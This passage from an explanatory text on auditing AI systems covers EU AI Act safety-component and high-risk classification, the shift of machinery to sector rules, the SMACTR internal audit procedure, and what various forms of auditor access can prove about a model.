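Repeated trials can also put an upper limit on how often the camera misses people. As with the medical chatbot, 3,000 independent trials without a miss would put the limit at about 0.1%, but only for the version tested and for people and conditions like those in the trials. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the training images included anyone in a wheelchair, and couldn't predict how the next version will behave. The auditor can, however, check that the contract requires the supplier to announce updates.

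The auditor can therefore conclude that the arm stopped in all 500 trials in which the camera was slow or disconnected, but not that the camera is safe.

Some suppliers can also withdraw a component. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form. A machine that depends on an online model needs to respond safely if it loses access, and an auditor can test this by cutting the connection.

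### What counts as a safety component

In the EU, the requirements for an AI component in a product depend largely on whether it is a "safety component". Under the definition as amended in July 2026, it can qualify either because it has a "safety function", meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or because its failure would endanger them. The original Act did not define a safety function. The preamble to the amendment now excludes from the first test systems that solely provide user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Such a system can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

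The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is energy efficiency, but it is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that only adjusts the heating schedule to a household's habits is not a safety component if a fault would cause no more than discomfort or higher bills. The draft predates the amendment and quotes the old definition, but it describes a safety function in almost the same words as the new one.

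The results for a factory's components are similar:

| Component | Intended purpose | Likely effect of a failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision stop on a robot | Preventing injuries | The arm hits someone | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Energy optimiser that switches idle motors off | Saving electricity | Higher bills | No |
| Energy optimiser that also controls how hard the arm brakes | Saving electricity | The arm stops too late | Yes, because of the danger if it fails |
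| Camera that looks for scratches on boxes | Quality control | Customers get scratched boxes | No |
| The same camera, if it also stops the line when it detects a hand | Quality control and preventing injuries | The line injures someone | Yes, because quality control is no longer its only purpose |

The collision stop is an easy case, and the Commission's draft lists a very similar vision system among its examples. The second energy optimiser is harder to classify because its status depends on the rest of the machine. If a separate mechanical limiter overrides any dangerous braking command, a fault in the optimiser may only waste electricity. The same optimiser might therefore be a safety component in one machine but not in another.

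To apply the first test, an auditor can read the instructions, technical documents and sales materials in which the provider states the intended purpose. For the second, the European Commission lists the system's architecture and an analysis of how it might fail as the main evidence. Late outputs count as failures, so the packing robot's slow signal would matter, but the danger has to be more than theoretical.

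Some quality-control cameras, such as one that checks brake discs for cracks, are difficult to classify. The camera's work is related to safety, so the preamble does not exclude it. But the camera is part of an inspection machine, and a missed crack would endanger a driver who may be hundreds of miles away. The definition does not specify whose safety counts. The Commission's draft considers danger "in the product context", which suggests that the context is the inspection machine and the people near it, but a regulator could reasonably take a broader view.

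The second test limits how much a provider can gain by describing a collision stop as a way to reduce downtime. Although the provider decides the intended purpose, an arm that fails to stop is dangerous however the provider describes it. The law firm Gowling WLG also notes that the draft guidelines allow regulators to treat connected AI systems as a single system, so a provider could not avoid the stricter rules by dividing its system into modules.

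A safety component is high-risk only if the product also belongs to a class that requires third-party assessment.

### Machinery moves to sector rules

The July amendment also changed which law sets the requirements for AI in machines. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and, for now, medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The article that classifies systems as high-risk still applies there, so the definition of a safety component still matters for robots.

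The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a type of law that it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. A paper on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website lists the main duties to carry over, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

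Manufacturers had campaigned for the change. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, argues that the old arrangement forced makers of industrial robots into costly double testing. The machinery association VDMA complained of "burdensome double regulation", according to plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

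Safety is arguably a better reason for sector audits than cost. The packing robot became dangerous because of a slow network, and an inspector who tests the whole machine is more likely to notice this than an AI specialist who tests only the camera. But the AI Act did not limit auditors to the component. According to the Commission's draft, assessors should evaluate an AI safety component as part of the product's overall safety assessment.

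The Act already allowed manufacturers to include AI checks in their existing risk and quality management. The amending Regulation's preamble is not entirely consistent about how much duplication remained. One passage says that the Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", while another says that applying it alongside the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, asked whether there was any evidence that the burden on machine makers was disproportionate. Any figure for that burden would have been an estimate, because the Act's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect for machines.

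### What a machine inspector might miss

The packing robot could stop all 50 times an inspector in a yellow safety vest walks up to it, but its camera might still miss the night-shift cleaners in their dark overalls if the training images contained few people dressed that way. The AI Act's data requirements would give an assessor a reason to ask about those images, but an ordinary machine inspection might not.

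DigitalEurope (2026), a technology trade association, supported moving more products to sector rules. It cites a finding by its critics at TÜV AI.Lab that 11 of the 12 product laws then in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. The critics concluded that moving the products covered by these laws to Section B would in effect exempt them. Testing companies such as TÜV may gain from stricter requirements, and manufacturers from looser ones, but anyone can check the count against the laws.

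Writing on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) make a similar argument about machinery in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. An inspector could test the brake before the forklift left the factory and still have no way to investigate the near miss. The law would also have to require logs, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems.

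The Commission has to carry the rules on logs and data over to machinery, but its list of rules to carry over omits Article 25, so a robot maker may have a weaker legal claim to its camera supplier's information than a lift maker has. The list also omits the AI Act's rules on assessors' expertise, which require organisations that assess high-risk systems to be designated for particular AI technologies, such as image processing or generative AI. Unless the Commission goes beyond its list or the Machinery Regulation fills the gap, an organisation could assess the packing robot without showing that it knows how to assess the camera.

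Ståhl and Romani's further objection, that safeguards for workers will be in limbo until the delegated act applies, is only partly right. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and already covers software and autonomous systems, and EUROGIP points out that its essential health and safety requirements remain fully in force. The AI Act's high-risk duties for other products do not start until 2 August 2028, so if the Commission meets its deadline, workers who use machines will get AI-specific protection no later than people who use those other products, such as lifts.

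In the meantime, if manufacturers follow the AI Act's harmonised standards, regulators will presume that their high-risk AI meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. The standards have also been slow to appear, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the high-risk duties.

For products still in Section A, the Commission may relax an AI Act duty only where the product law already gives equal or better protection. For machinery, lawmakers removed the duties first and left the Commission to write replacements in a delegated act. If that act is late, or Parliament or the Council rejects it, the AI Act's duties will not automatically apply to machines again. A lift maker would then have to meet the AI Act's data and logging requirements from August 2028, while the maker of the packing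 robot would have no equivalent duties.

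## High-risk as a legal category

In EU law, "high-risk" refers to the harm a use of AI could cause and has little to do with how the system works. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk uses as those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as sorting CVs or scoring borrowers. A simple formula fitted to old hiring decisions can therefore be high-risk, while a large language model sold only for writing birthday poems is not.

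The high-risk label also doesn't show whether anyone can audit a system. The EU lists polygraphs and similar police tools as high-risk, but to test one, an auditor would need interviews in which somebody knows for certain who lied. Film recommenders are not on the list, though their owners learn within hours whether people watched what the system suggested.

Auditors still need to know a system's class, because it determines which legal criteria apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that most of the AI Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems.

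### Products and listed uses

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product law requires third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which has 25 entries in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

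Most AI in these areas is not high-risk, because the list covers only particular uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 give many examples on both sides of the line:

| Area | High-risk use | Similar use outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Comparing faces in CCTV recordings with a database of convicted criminals | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport |
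| Employment | Ranking applicants for an employer | Ranking vacancies for a jobseeker, who alone sees the result |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's creditworthiness from its accounts |

A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person make the final decision. According to the draft, human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the use is on the list. New York employers can avoid Local Law 144 by giving a hiring score no more weight than the CV and the interview, but in the EU a hiring system is still high-risk if its score appreciably influences the decision.

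### The exception for narrow tasks

A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does at least one of the following:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
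4. It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before an assessment.

A system that meets one of four conditions can be exempt from the high-risk category, on the reasoning that it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for qualifies as a procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it is a value judgement. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm commentary, notes that the draft seems to leave no general exemption for harmless systems, so a system that its provider can show is safe is still high-risk unless it meets one of the four conditions.

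A system that profiles people cannot use the exception. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, a tool that checks a company's past hiring decisions for inconsistencies can be exempt under the third condition if it uses anonymised records and does not evaluate anyone's personal characteristics. The tool is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

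The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the assessment, overrule it and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### What a system is for

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, as the provider states it. That purpose is easy to establish for a product with a name like "Candidate Ranker", but much harder for a general assistant that can rank candidates, mark essays and draft a reply to a landlord.

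Under the European Commission's draft, the intended purpose of such systems depends on everything the provider has published about them. If these materials present a system as broadly usable, and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, then its intended purpose includes high-risk uses and the system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. For example, a provider could not rely on terms that exclude recruitment if its promotional video shows a recruiter uploading CVs.

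*Regulating AI Agents* reads the draft as requiring providers to both limit the purpose and exclude high-risk uses across all their materials. The draft's wording is a little more lenient. A company that consistently presents a general model as a coding assistant has limited the model's application, and probably doesn't need to explicitly exclude its use in deciding asylum claims. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers of agents ask "what will deployers use our agent for", and which uses are reasonably foreseeable, instead of whether the technology is high-risk.

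Courts may reject the draft's approach. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends and has specified, so a provider that never mentioned recruitment could argue that it never specified that use. The draft also relies on which uses are reasonably foreseeable, but the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. The Commission's best reply is that a company that advertises an assistant "for any task" has specified a purpose that includes ranking CVs. This seems right for the broadest advertising but less convincing for a provider that merely describes its product vaguely.

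The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also late. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) gives the original deadline as 2 February 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have adopted one by early December 2026, so anyone classifying a system now should record that they used the draft.

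### Four cases

| System | Is the use on the list? | Does the exception apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | Yes | No | High-risk |
| Tool that only reformats CVs | Yes | Yes | Not high-risk, but the provider must register it |
| General assistant that an employer uses to rank CVs | Yes | No | High-risk, with either the developer or the employer as provider |
| Risk score for licence applicants | Probably not | Not needed | Not high-risk |

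The CV ranker is easy to classify. Scoring people is not a narrow procedural task, and evaluating their suitability for a job is profiling.

The European Commission's draft exempts a reformatting tool that extracts the contents of CVs and files them in a database for recruiters to search, because the tool has no material impact on selection. But the draft treats a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. If a recruiter types "five years in sales" and the software returns 30 of 400 CVs, either description could fit. A provider would be more likely to qualify for the exemption if its search only matched the recruiter's exact words, without assessing near matches.

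An exempt tool can also do harm. If it misread dates on CVs from one country and recorded ten years of experience as one year, applicants from that country would disappear from the recruiter's search results, and no later audit of the recruiter's decisions would find the cause. An auditor could test for this in an afternoon, but the high-risk rules would not require it.

The interview summariser falls between the first two cases. According to the draft, software that displays an unaltered employment history may be outside the list, while software that produces competence profiles which affect shortlisting is within it. A summary that says a candidate has "strong leadership skills" is therefore more clearly covered by EU law than by New York's. A factual summary that leaves things out is harder to classify, because omissions can affect the decision as much as an explicit judgement.

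**The general assistant** is already high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for anything, and the developer then has the provider's duties. If the developer has consistently excluded recruitment, the assistant is not high-risk until an employer uses it to rank applicants. The employer has then changed the assistant's intended purpose and, under Article 25, becomes the provider. *Data Protection Report* warns that companies can do this by accident and recommends technical controls as well as a written policy.

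An employer in this position would have to document and assess a model that another company built. The European Union's July 2026 amendment requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. However, this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The statement that makes the employer responsible may therefore also leave it without the evidence it needs. The employer might still invoke the separate rule on written agreements with suppliers, but an original provider that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one. The employer would do better to buy a product made for recruitment.

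**The licence score** could be a city's estimate of how likely an applicant for a taxi licence is to break the rules. A driver with a bad score may lose their livelihood. Annex III covers eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and the selection of workers, but it does not mention licences. A lawyer might still argue that a taxi licence concerns access to self-employment. The amendment's preamble gives risk scores for permits and licences as an example of AI that is outside the high-risk class but has biases that can restrict people's rights.

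Sometimes the classification depends only on whom the AI is used for. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so the draft does not count this as law enforcement. If the police asked the firm to run the same software on the same people for an investigation, the firm would be acting on behalf of the police, and the use could be high-risk.

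### Who assesses conformity

Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system. It must then declare conformity, affix the CE mark and, for most listed uses, register the system.

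For seven of the eight areas on the list, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented. A vendor of CV-ranking software or a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system therefore needs no outside assessor.

Biometrics is the only area where a notified body may have to take part in the assessment. A biometrics provider can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Few such standards exist so far, so most providers would currently need an outside assessment. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office is generally responsible for that assessment but must have a notified body carry it out.

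AI in products goes through the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards skip outside assessment by a notified body. The European Union's amendment confirms that they may still do so when the product contains high-risk AI, if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

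*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports an objection by the legal scholar Martin Ebers that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. This is true for hiring and credit systems, at least before release. Regulators can inspect the documents later, and the threat of a fine may keep many providers honest. But even an honest vendor has to choose the accuracy threshold as well as check whether its model meets it, as under ISO/IEC 42001. This is because Article 15, which *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough* (2026) examines, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. *Bounding the Black Box* adds that no major framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. An outside assessor would have the same difficulty, but would not be judging its own product.

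### A system with 25 purposes

The requirements are written for providers who know who will use the system and for what. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), risk management includes estimating how likely each harm is when people use the system as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. If the provider of a general assistant excludes no uses, all 25 listed uses could count as intended purposes.

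| Requirement | CV ranker | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Unfair rejections, CVs written to fool the model and a few other harms | Harms in hiring, exams, asylum, credit and every other use that the provider has not excluded |
| Data | Applications like those that employers receive | No single group of people for the data to represent |
| Accuracy | A measure of how well the ranking picks out suitable applicants | A different measure for each use |
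| Human oversight | A recruiter who can disregard the ranking | An unknown reader with unknown training |

The amount of testing grows quickly. For the medical chatbot, it took 3,000 clean prompts to rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%. To do the same separately for each listed use in each of the EU's 24 official languages, the provider of a general assistant would need

25 × 24 × 3,000 = 1,800,000 cases

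with no serious error in any of them. The Act does not demand this particular test, and a provider could reasonably combine similar uses. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as a serious error in each use, and that takes experts in hiring, policing, insurance and so on. Most developers of general assistants will probably exclude high-risk uses instead, and leave companies that build products for one use to do the testing. That would be a sensible division of labour as long as the developers give those companies the information they need.

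### Why the rules start late

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union postponed them because standards and other guidance were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the standards are behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, on quality management, which helps an auditor examine the vendor of a CV ranker. The rest were still in development, including those on data and accuracy, which would help an auditor examine the ranker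 itself.

An auditor can already use the Act's requirements as voluntary criteria. The audit report should explain that these requirements do not yet bind the provider, and that the auditor had to interpret words such as "appropriate" without a standard. Systems released before the rules apply may be exempt until their design changes.

### Should audits concentrate on high-risk uses?

A fixed list of high-risk uses lets regulators require documents for only some AI systems. If every system needed the same documents, a bakery would have to prepare them for its sales forecasts, and competent assessors would have less time for credit scores. A list also lets a vendor find out which duties it will have before it builds a product. Its main advantage over more precise methods is that regulators can apply it before any evidence exists. If they instead classified each system by how much harm it does,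 they would have to examine every system first.

The drawback is that the list will contain errors. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that lawmakers and the Commission based the classes on an abstract assessment of risk and have never presented a method for calculating it. So nobody can check why targeted job advertisements are on the list and risk scores for licences are not. For systems outside the high-risk class, the Act only encourages providers to follow voluntary codes. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes AI outside all the Act's categories as mostly unregulated by it, though other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law, still apply.

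Ebers also calls the categories inflexible. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Licence scores might qualify under essential public services. To cover a harmful use in a new area, Parliament and the member states would have to change the law.

Providers have limited control over whether their systems count as high-risk, even though they state the intended purpose. The draft guidelines consider a provider's whole presentation of a system, regulators can reclassify it, and an employer that repurposes an assistant takes on the provider's duties. But the registration rules leave a gap. A provider must register if it relies on the narrow-task exception, but not if it decides that its tool isn't on the high-risk list at all. A provider with a doubtful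 case could choose the second argument, and regulators would then find no entry for the tool in the register.

Lawmakers can write rules that cover more than a system's stated purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images and whose providers lack adequate safeguards. This test works for a narrow and plainly harmful output. If it also decided which systems are high-risk, almost every capable assistant would qualify, because people can foreseeably use any of them to rank CVs. The high-risk category would then no longer help anyone set priorities.

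The list is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must complete an assessment before release, but a poor way for an organisation to choose which of its own systems to audit. The city with the taxi licences should audit its risk score because a driver can lose their job through a mistake, whether or not Annex III mentions licences. The July amendment makes such an audit easier by allowing providers and deployers of systems outside the high-risk class to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias and they follow its safeguards. The amendment does not oblige them to look for bias, so the city would have to decide to do so itself.

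## Audits during development

Suppose the city with the taxi licences has not built its risk score yet. An auditor who starts now can examine the plan, and then each part of the project as the team produces it, though there is no model to test yet. Problems are usually easiest to fix at this point, which is why Kim and colleagues favour early assurance. The auditor can also advise the city not to build the score at all.

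| What exists | What an auditor can conclude | What the auditor still can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Whether the city has a problem that a score could solve | Whether this score will solve it |
| Problem definition | Whether the model will predict what the city cares about | How well any model can predict it |
| Data | Whether the records are accurate and cover the people who apply | What a model will learn from them |
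| Training choices | Whether the team had good reasons for them | How the finished model behaves |
| Candidate models | How each one responds to chosen inputs | How the released version will behave alongside other software |
| Test results | Whether the chosen model met the criteria on the test cases | What the score does to applicants and passengers |

The first three rows alone can be enough to stop a project. For example, the auditor can check police records to see whether most serious offences in the city's taxis involve people driving without a licence. If so, a score for licence applicants won't prevent most of them.

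The problem definition may be flawed even if the need is real. The team will probably train the model to predict recorded violations, because the city has that data. Suppose day and night drivers both break a rule on 5% of their shifts, but inspectors check each day driver on 10 shifts a year and each night driver on 40. The average day driver will have 0.5 recorded violations a year and the average night driver will have 2. A model trained on these records would rate night drivers as four times worse, even if the team built it well.

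A sound purpose and good data don't justify releasing the score, though. The team could still train a bad model, and nobody has yet lost a licence because of the score, so there are no effects on people to measure.

Training choices are harder to judge in advance. Cen and Alur recount that, around 2017, Facebook weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to justify the weight or drop it. An auditor could have asked why one reaction was worth five likes, but nobody could have measured the link between angry reactions and bad posts from the formula alone, because it depended on how people used Facebook.

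Once there are candidate models, the auditor can test them, but also has to check how the team chose between them. Suppose the team tries 20 models on the same 400 past cases and keeps the best. If every model is really 80% accurate, chance gives each result a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

and the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, if their errors are independent. Models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller. Cen and Alur warn more generally that reusing data across audits invalidates basic statistical guarantees. The auditor can avoid this by keeping back some cases that the team never sees and testing only the winner on them.

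### A five-stage internal audit

Much of the later work on auditing during development builds on a procedure from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), a paper written mostly by people at Google. A dedicated team of employees audits a product before launch against the company's own AI principles, such as safety and non-discrimination. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection). The paper illustrates it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

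In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors its requirements document and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors do little work on the system itself at this point. They write an ethical review of the proposed use and an assessment of its social impact, looking at similar products and asking who could be harmed and how badly. The worst outcome for the photo booth is an annoyed or excluded customer, while a mistake by the screening tool could leave a child to die or separate a family.

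During mapping, the auditors review the existing work and identify and interview the people who built each part, because decisions that each made sense locally can combine into a failure. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method common in aerospace, which lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For example, false alarms from the screening tool would overwhelm staff as well as harm families, and the smile detector could fail people with autism and people from cultures where one doesn't smile for photographs.

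The auditors then use a checklist to collect the documents that development should have produced. Two of the most useful are a datasheet, which describes a dataset and how it was collected, and a model card, which gives a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. In the smile detector's training data, 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors know to test the detector on older faces. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the product team write it.

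In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They might show the smile detector pictures chosen to cause errors, and give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether it associates race or poverty with abuse. They then rank each risk by its likelihood, which they estimate partly from these tests, and by its severity, which they judged earlier.

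In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles. They work with the engineers to plan how to reduce the risks, write a summary report and collect all the documents in a "design history file". Makers of medical devices keep such files so that others can reconstruct how they made key decisions. In the example, the consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, make the automatic trigger optional and then release the detector. It might cancel the screening tool.

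Both clients are invented, so the examples illustrate the procedure but don't show that it would catch problems in a real company. The procedure also sets no pass mark for differences between groups, although Raji and colleagues suggest the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering.

### What the procedure takes for granted

In Raji and colleagues' framework, auditors know what the product is for, can get documents from the people who built it, and deal with one product team. These conditions would probably hold for the city's licence score if city staff built it, but they are much less likely to hold for a general-purpose model.

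The procedure depends on knowing the system's use from the first stage. Raji and colleagues point out that one algorithm could identify either cats or tumours, with very different risks. If the requirements document describes a model that "helps with any task involving text", the auditors can't tell how severe an invented fact would be, because it could appear in a birthday poem or a court filing.

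Auditors also have a harder time getting cooperation from another company. If the city builds its score on a supplier's model, its auditors can't order the supplier to write a missing datasheet. Even the supplier's own auditors may have to trace decisions through separate groups for data, training, safety filters and the finished product, and they can't yet interview the companies that will later build applications on the model.

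The speed of development also makes auditing difficult. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, and warns that auditing a model may be infeasible while its developer is still changing it rapidly. Access controls, monitoring and the power to stop a release change more slowly, so audits of them stay valid for longer. But like other process audits, they can't establish how dangerous the model is.

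Developers of general-purpose models therefore often test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, instead of for failures in one known use. The five stages can still work for each product built on such a model, provided the product's auditors can find out enough about the model.

### What each form of access can prove

| Access | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
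| Queries | That this version gives a certain output for a certain input | Why it does so, or what the developer intended |
| Model internals | Capabilities and weaknesses that ordinary queries miss | How people will use the model |
| Training data | That a group is missing, or that dangerous material is present | What the model learned from the data |
| Policies, procedures and minutes | What the company decided and how it designed its controls | Whether staff follow them |
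| Interviews and incident records | How people work in practice | How the model behaves |

Cen and Alur consider queries the minimum for a meaningful audit and compare them to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the model's weights can also inspect every part of the model. There are several levels of access in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible word. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only the answers would probably need thousands of attempts to notice, but one who also sees the probabilities could read that rate from a single attempt.

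Another intermediate step is to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. This can bring out abilities that the model's refusals normally hide. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also recommends testing versions that haven't been trained to refuse. If such a version fails to help with a cyberattack, that is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a refusal from the public product would be.

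Charnock and colleagues treat time, access to the model and information about it as separate, because more of one can't make up for a lack of another. They combine access and information into three levels, from queries with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. The levels describe what a company gives its evaluators, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit supports.

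Time is often the scarcest of the three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, so even full access to a model's internals is of limited use.

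Auditors can reach modest conclusions from documents without access to the model. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether somebody could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, to a dangerous level. METR worked only from descriptions of the method, so it could recommend improvements but couldn't confirm the results.

Documents are weakest as evidence of what people do. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it had left known security holes unpatched. An auditor who read the policies would have found them in order, but one who asked the engineers for last month's list of unpatched machines might have found the problem.

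Companies have real reasons to limit access. For example, an outsider who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size, and anyone could misuse leaked weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can largely manage these risks by letting evaluators work on site or through a controlled interface, so the weights never leave the company's servers.

A company's incentive to disclose also depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur observe that if an auditor presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, the company gains by disclosing little. If the auditor presumes noncompliance, the company has to supply the evidence that it complies. Brundage and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the auditor draws an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

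### Access before anyone uses the system

A company's own auditors often have their best access during development. Raji and colleagues note that internal auditors can see the training data and intermediate models, which companies usually keep from outsiders. The team is also still together, and nobody has deleted the rejected models yet.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists full access as typical of internal teams and query-only access as typical of independent researchers. Before release, independent researchers may have no access. They can query the public product later, but its filters may hide what the model can do, and query limits may make their samples too small.

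Even an auditor with complete access during development has almost no evidence of how the system works in real use. The city's auditor could inspect every number in the licence score and still not know whether clerks will treat a score of 70 as an automatic refusal. Drivers might also stop reporting minor accidents once they learn that reports count against them, which would make the city's records less reliable. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment.

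The city could ask a few clerks to try the score on old applications. This would be better than nothing, but the clerks would know that nobody's licence depended on their answers, and they would probably have more time for each case than usual. An audit at this stage can show that the model met the city's criteria on 600 cases the team had never seen, but not that the score treats applicants fairly.

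### The tested version and the released version

Giving evaluators more time to test a model can make their results more outdated. If a developer updates a model every week, an evaluation that takes 20 business days will end with results for a version about four updates old. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one the company releases. The same problem can affect the conformity assessment that a provider completes before sale.

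*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders could match published safety tests to the models that nine companies offer through their APIs. Seven of the nine published quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version tested, and none of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the version they were using was the one in the safety report.

OpenAI documents GPT-5 extensively, for example, but its report on the model's safety tests doesn't give the date of the version behind each result. The report covers systems called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", although customers can request a dated version, such as that of 7 August 2025. An auditor who got a different result couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the original test was wrong.

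Anthropic states that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but a reader who treats these figures as measurements of the released version will probably overestimate the danger.

One of Abraham and Bucknall scored the companies and the other checked the evidence, so a second scorer might have judged some cases differently. They also looked only at what outsiders can see. The companies may well keep better records internally, in which case an auditor with inside access could match the versions. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do this from the second of their assurance levels upwards.

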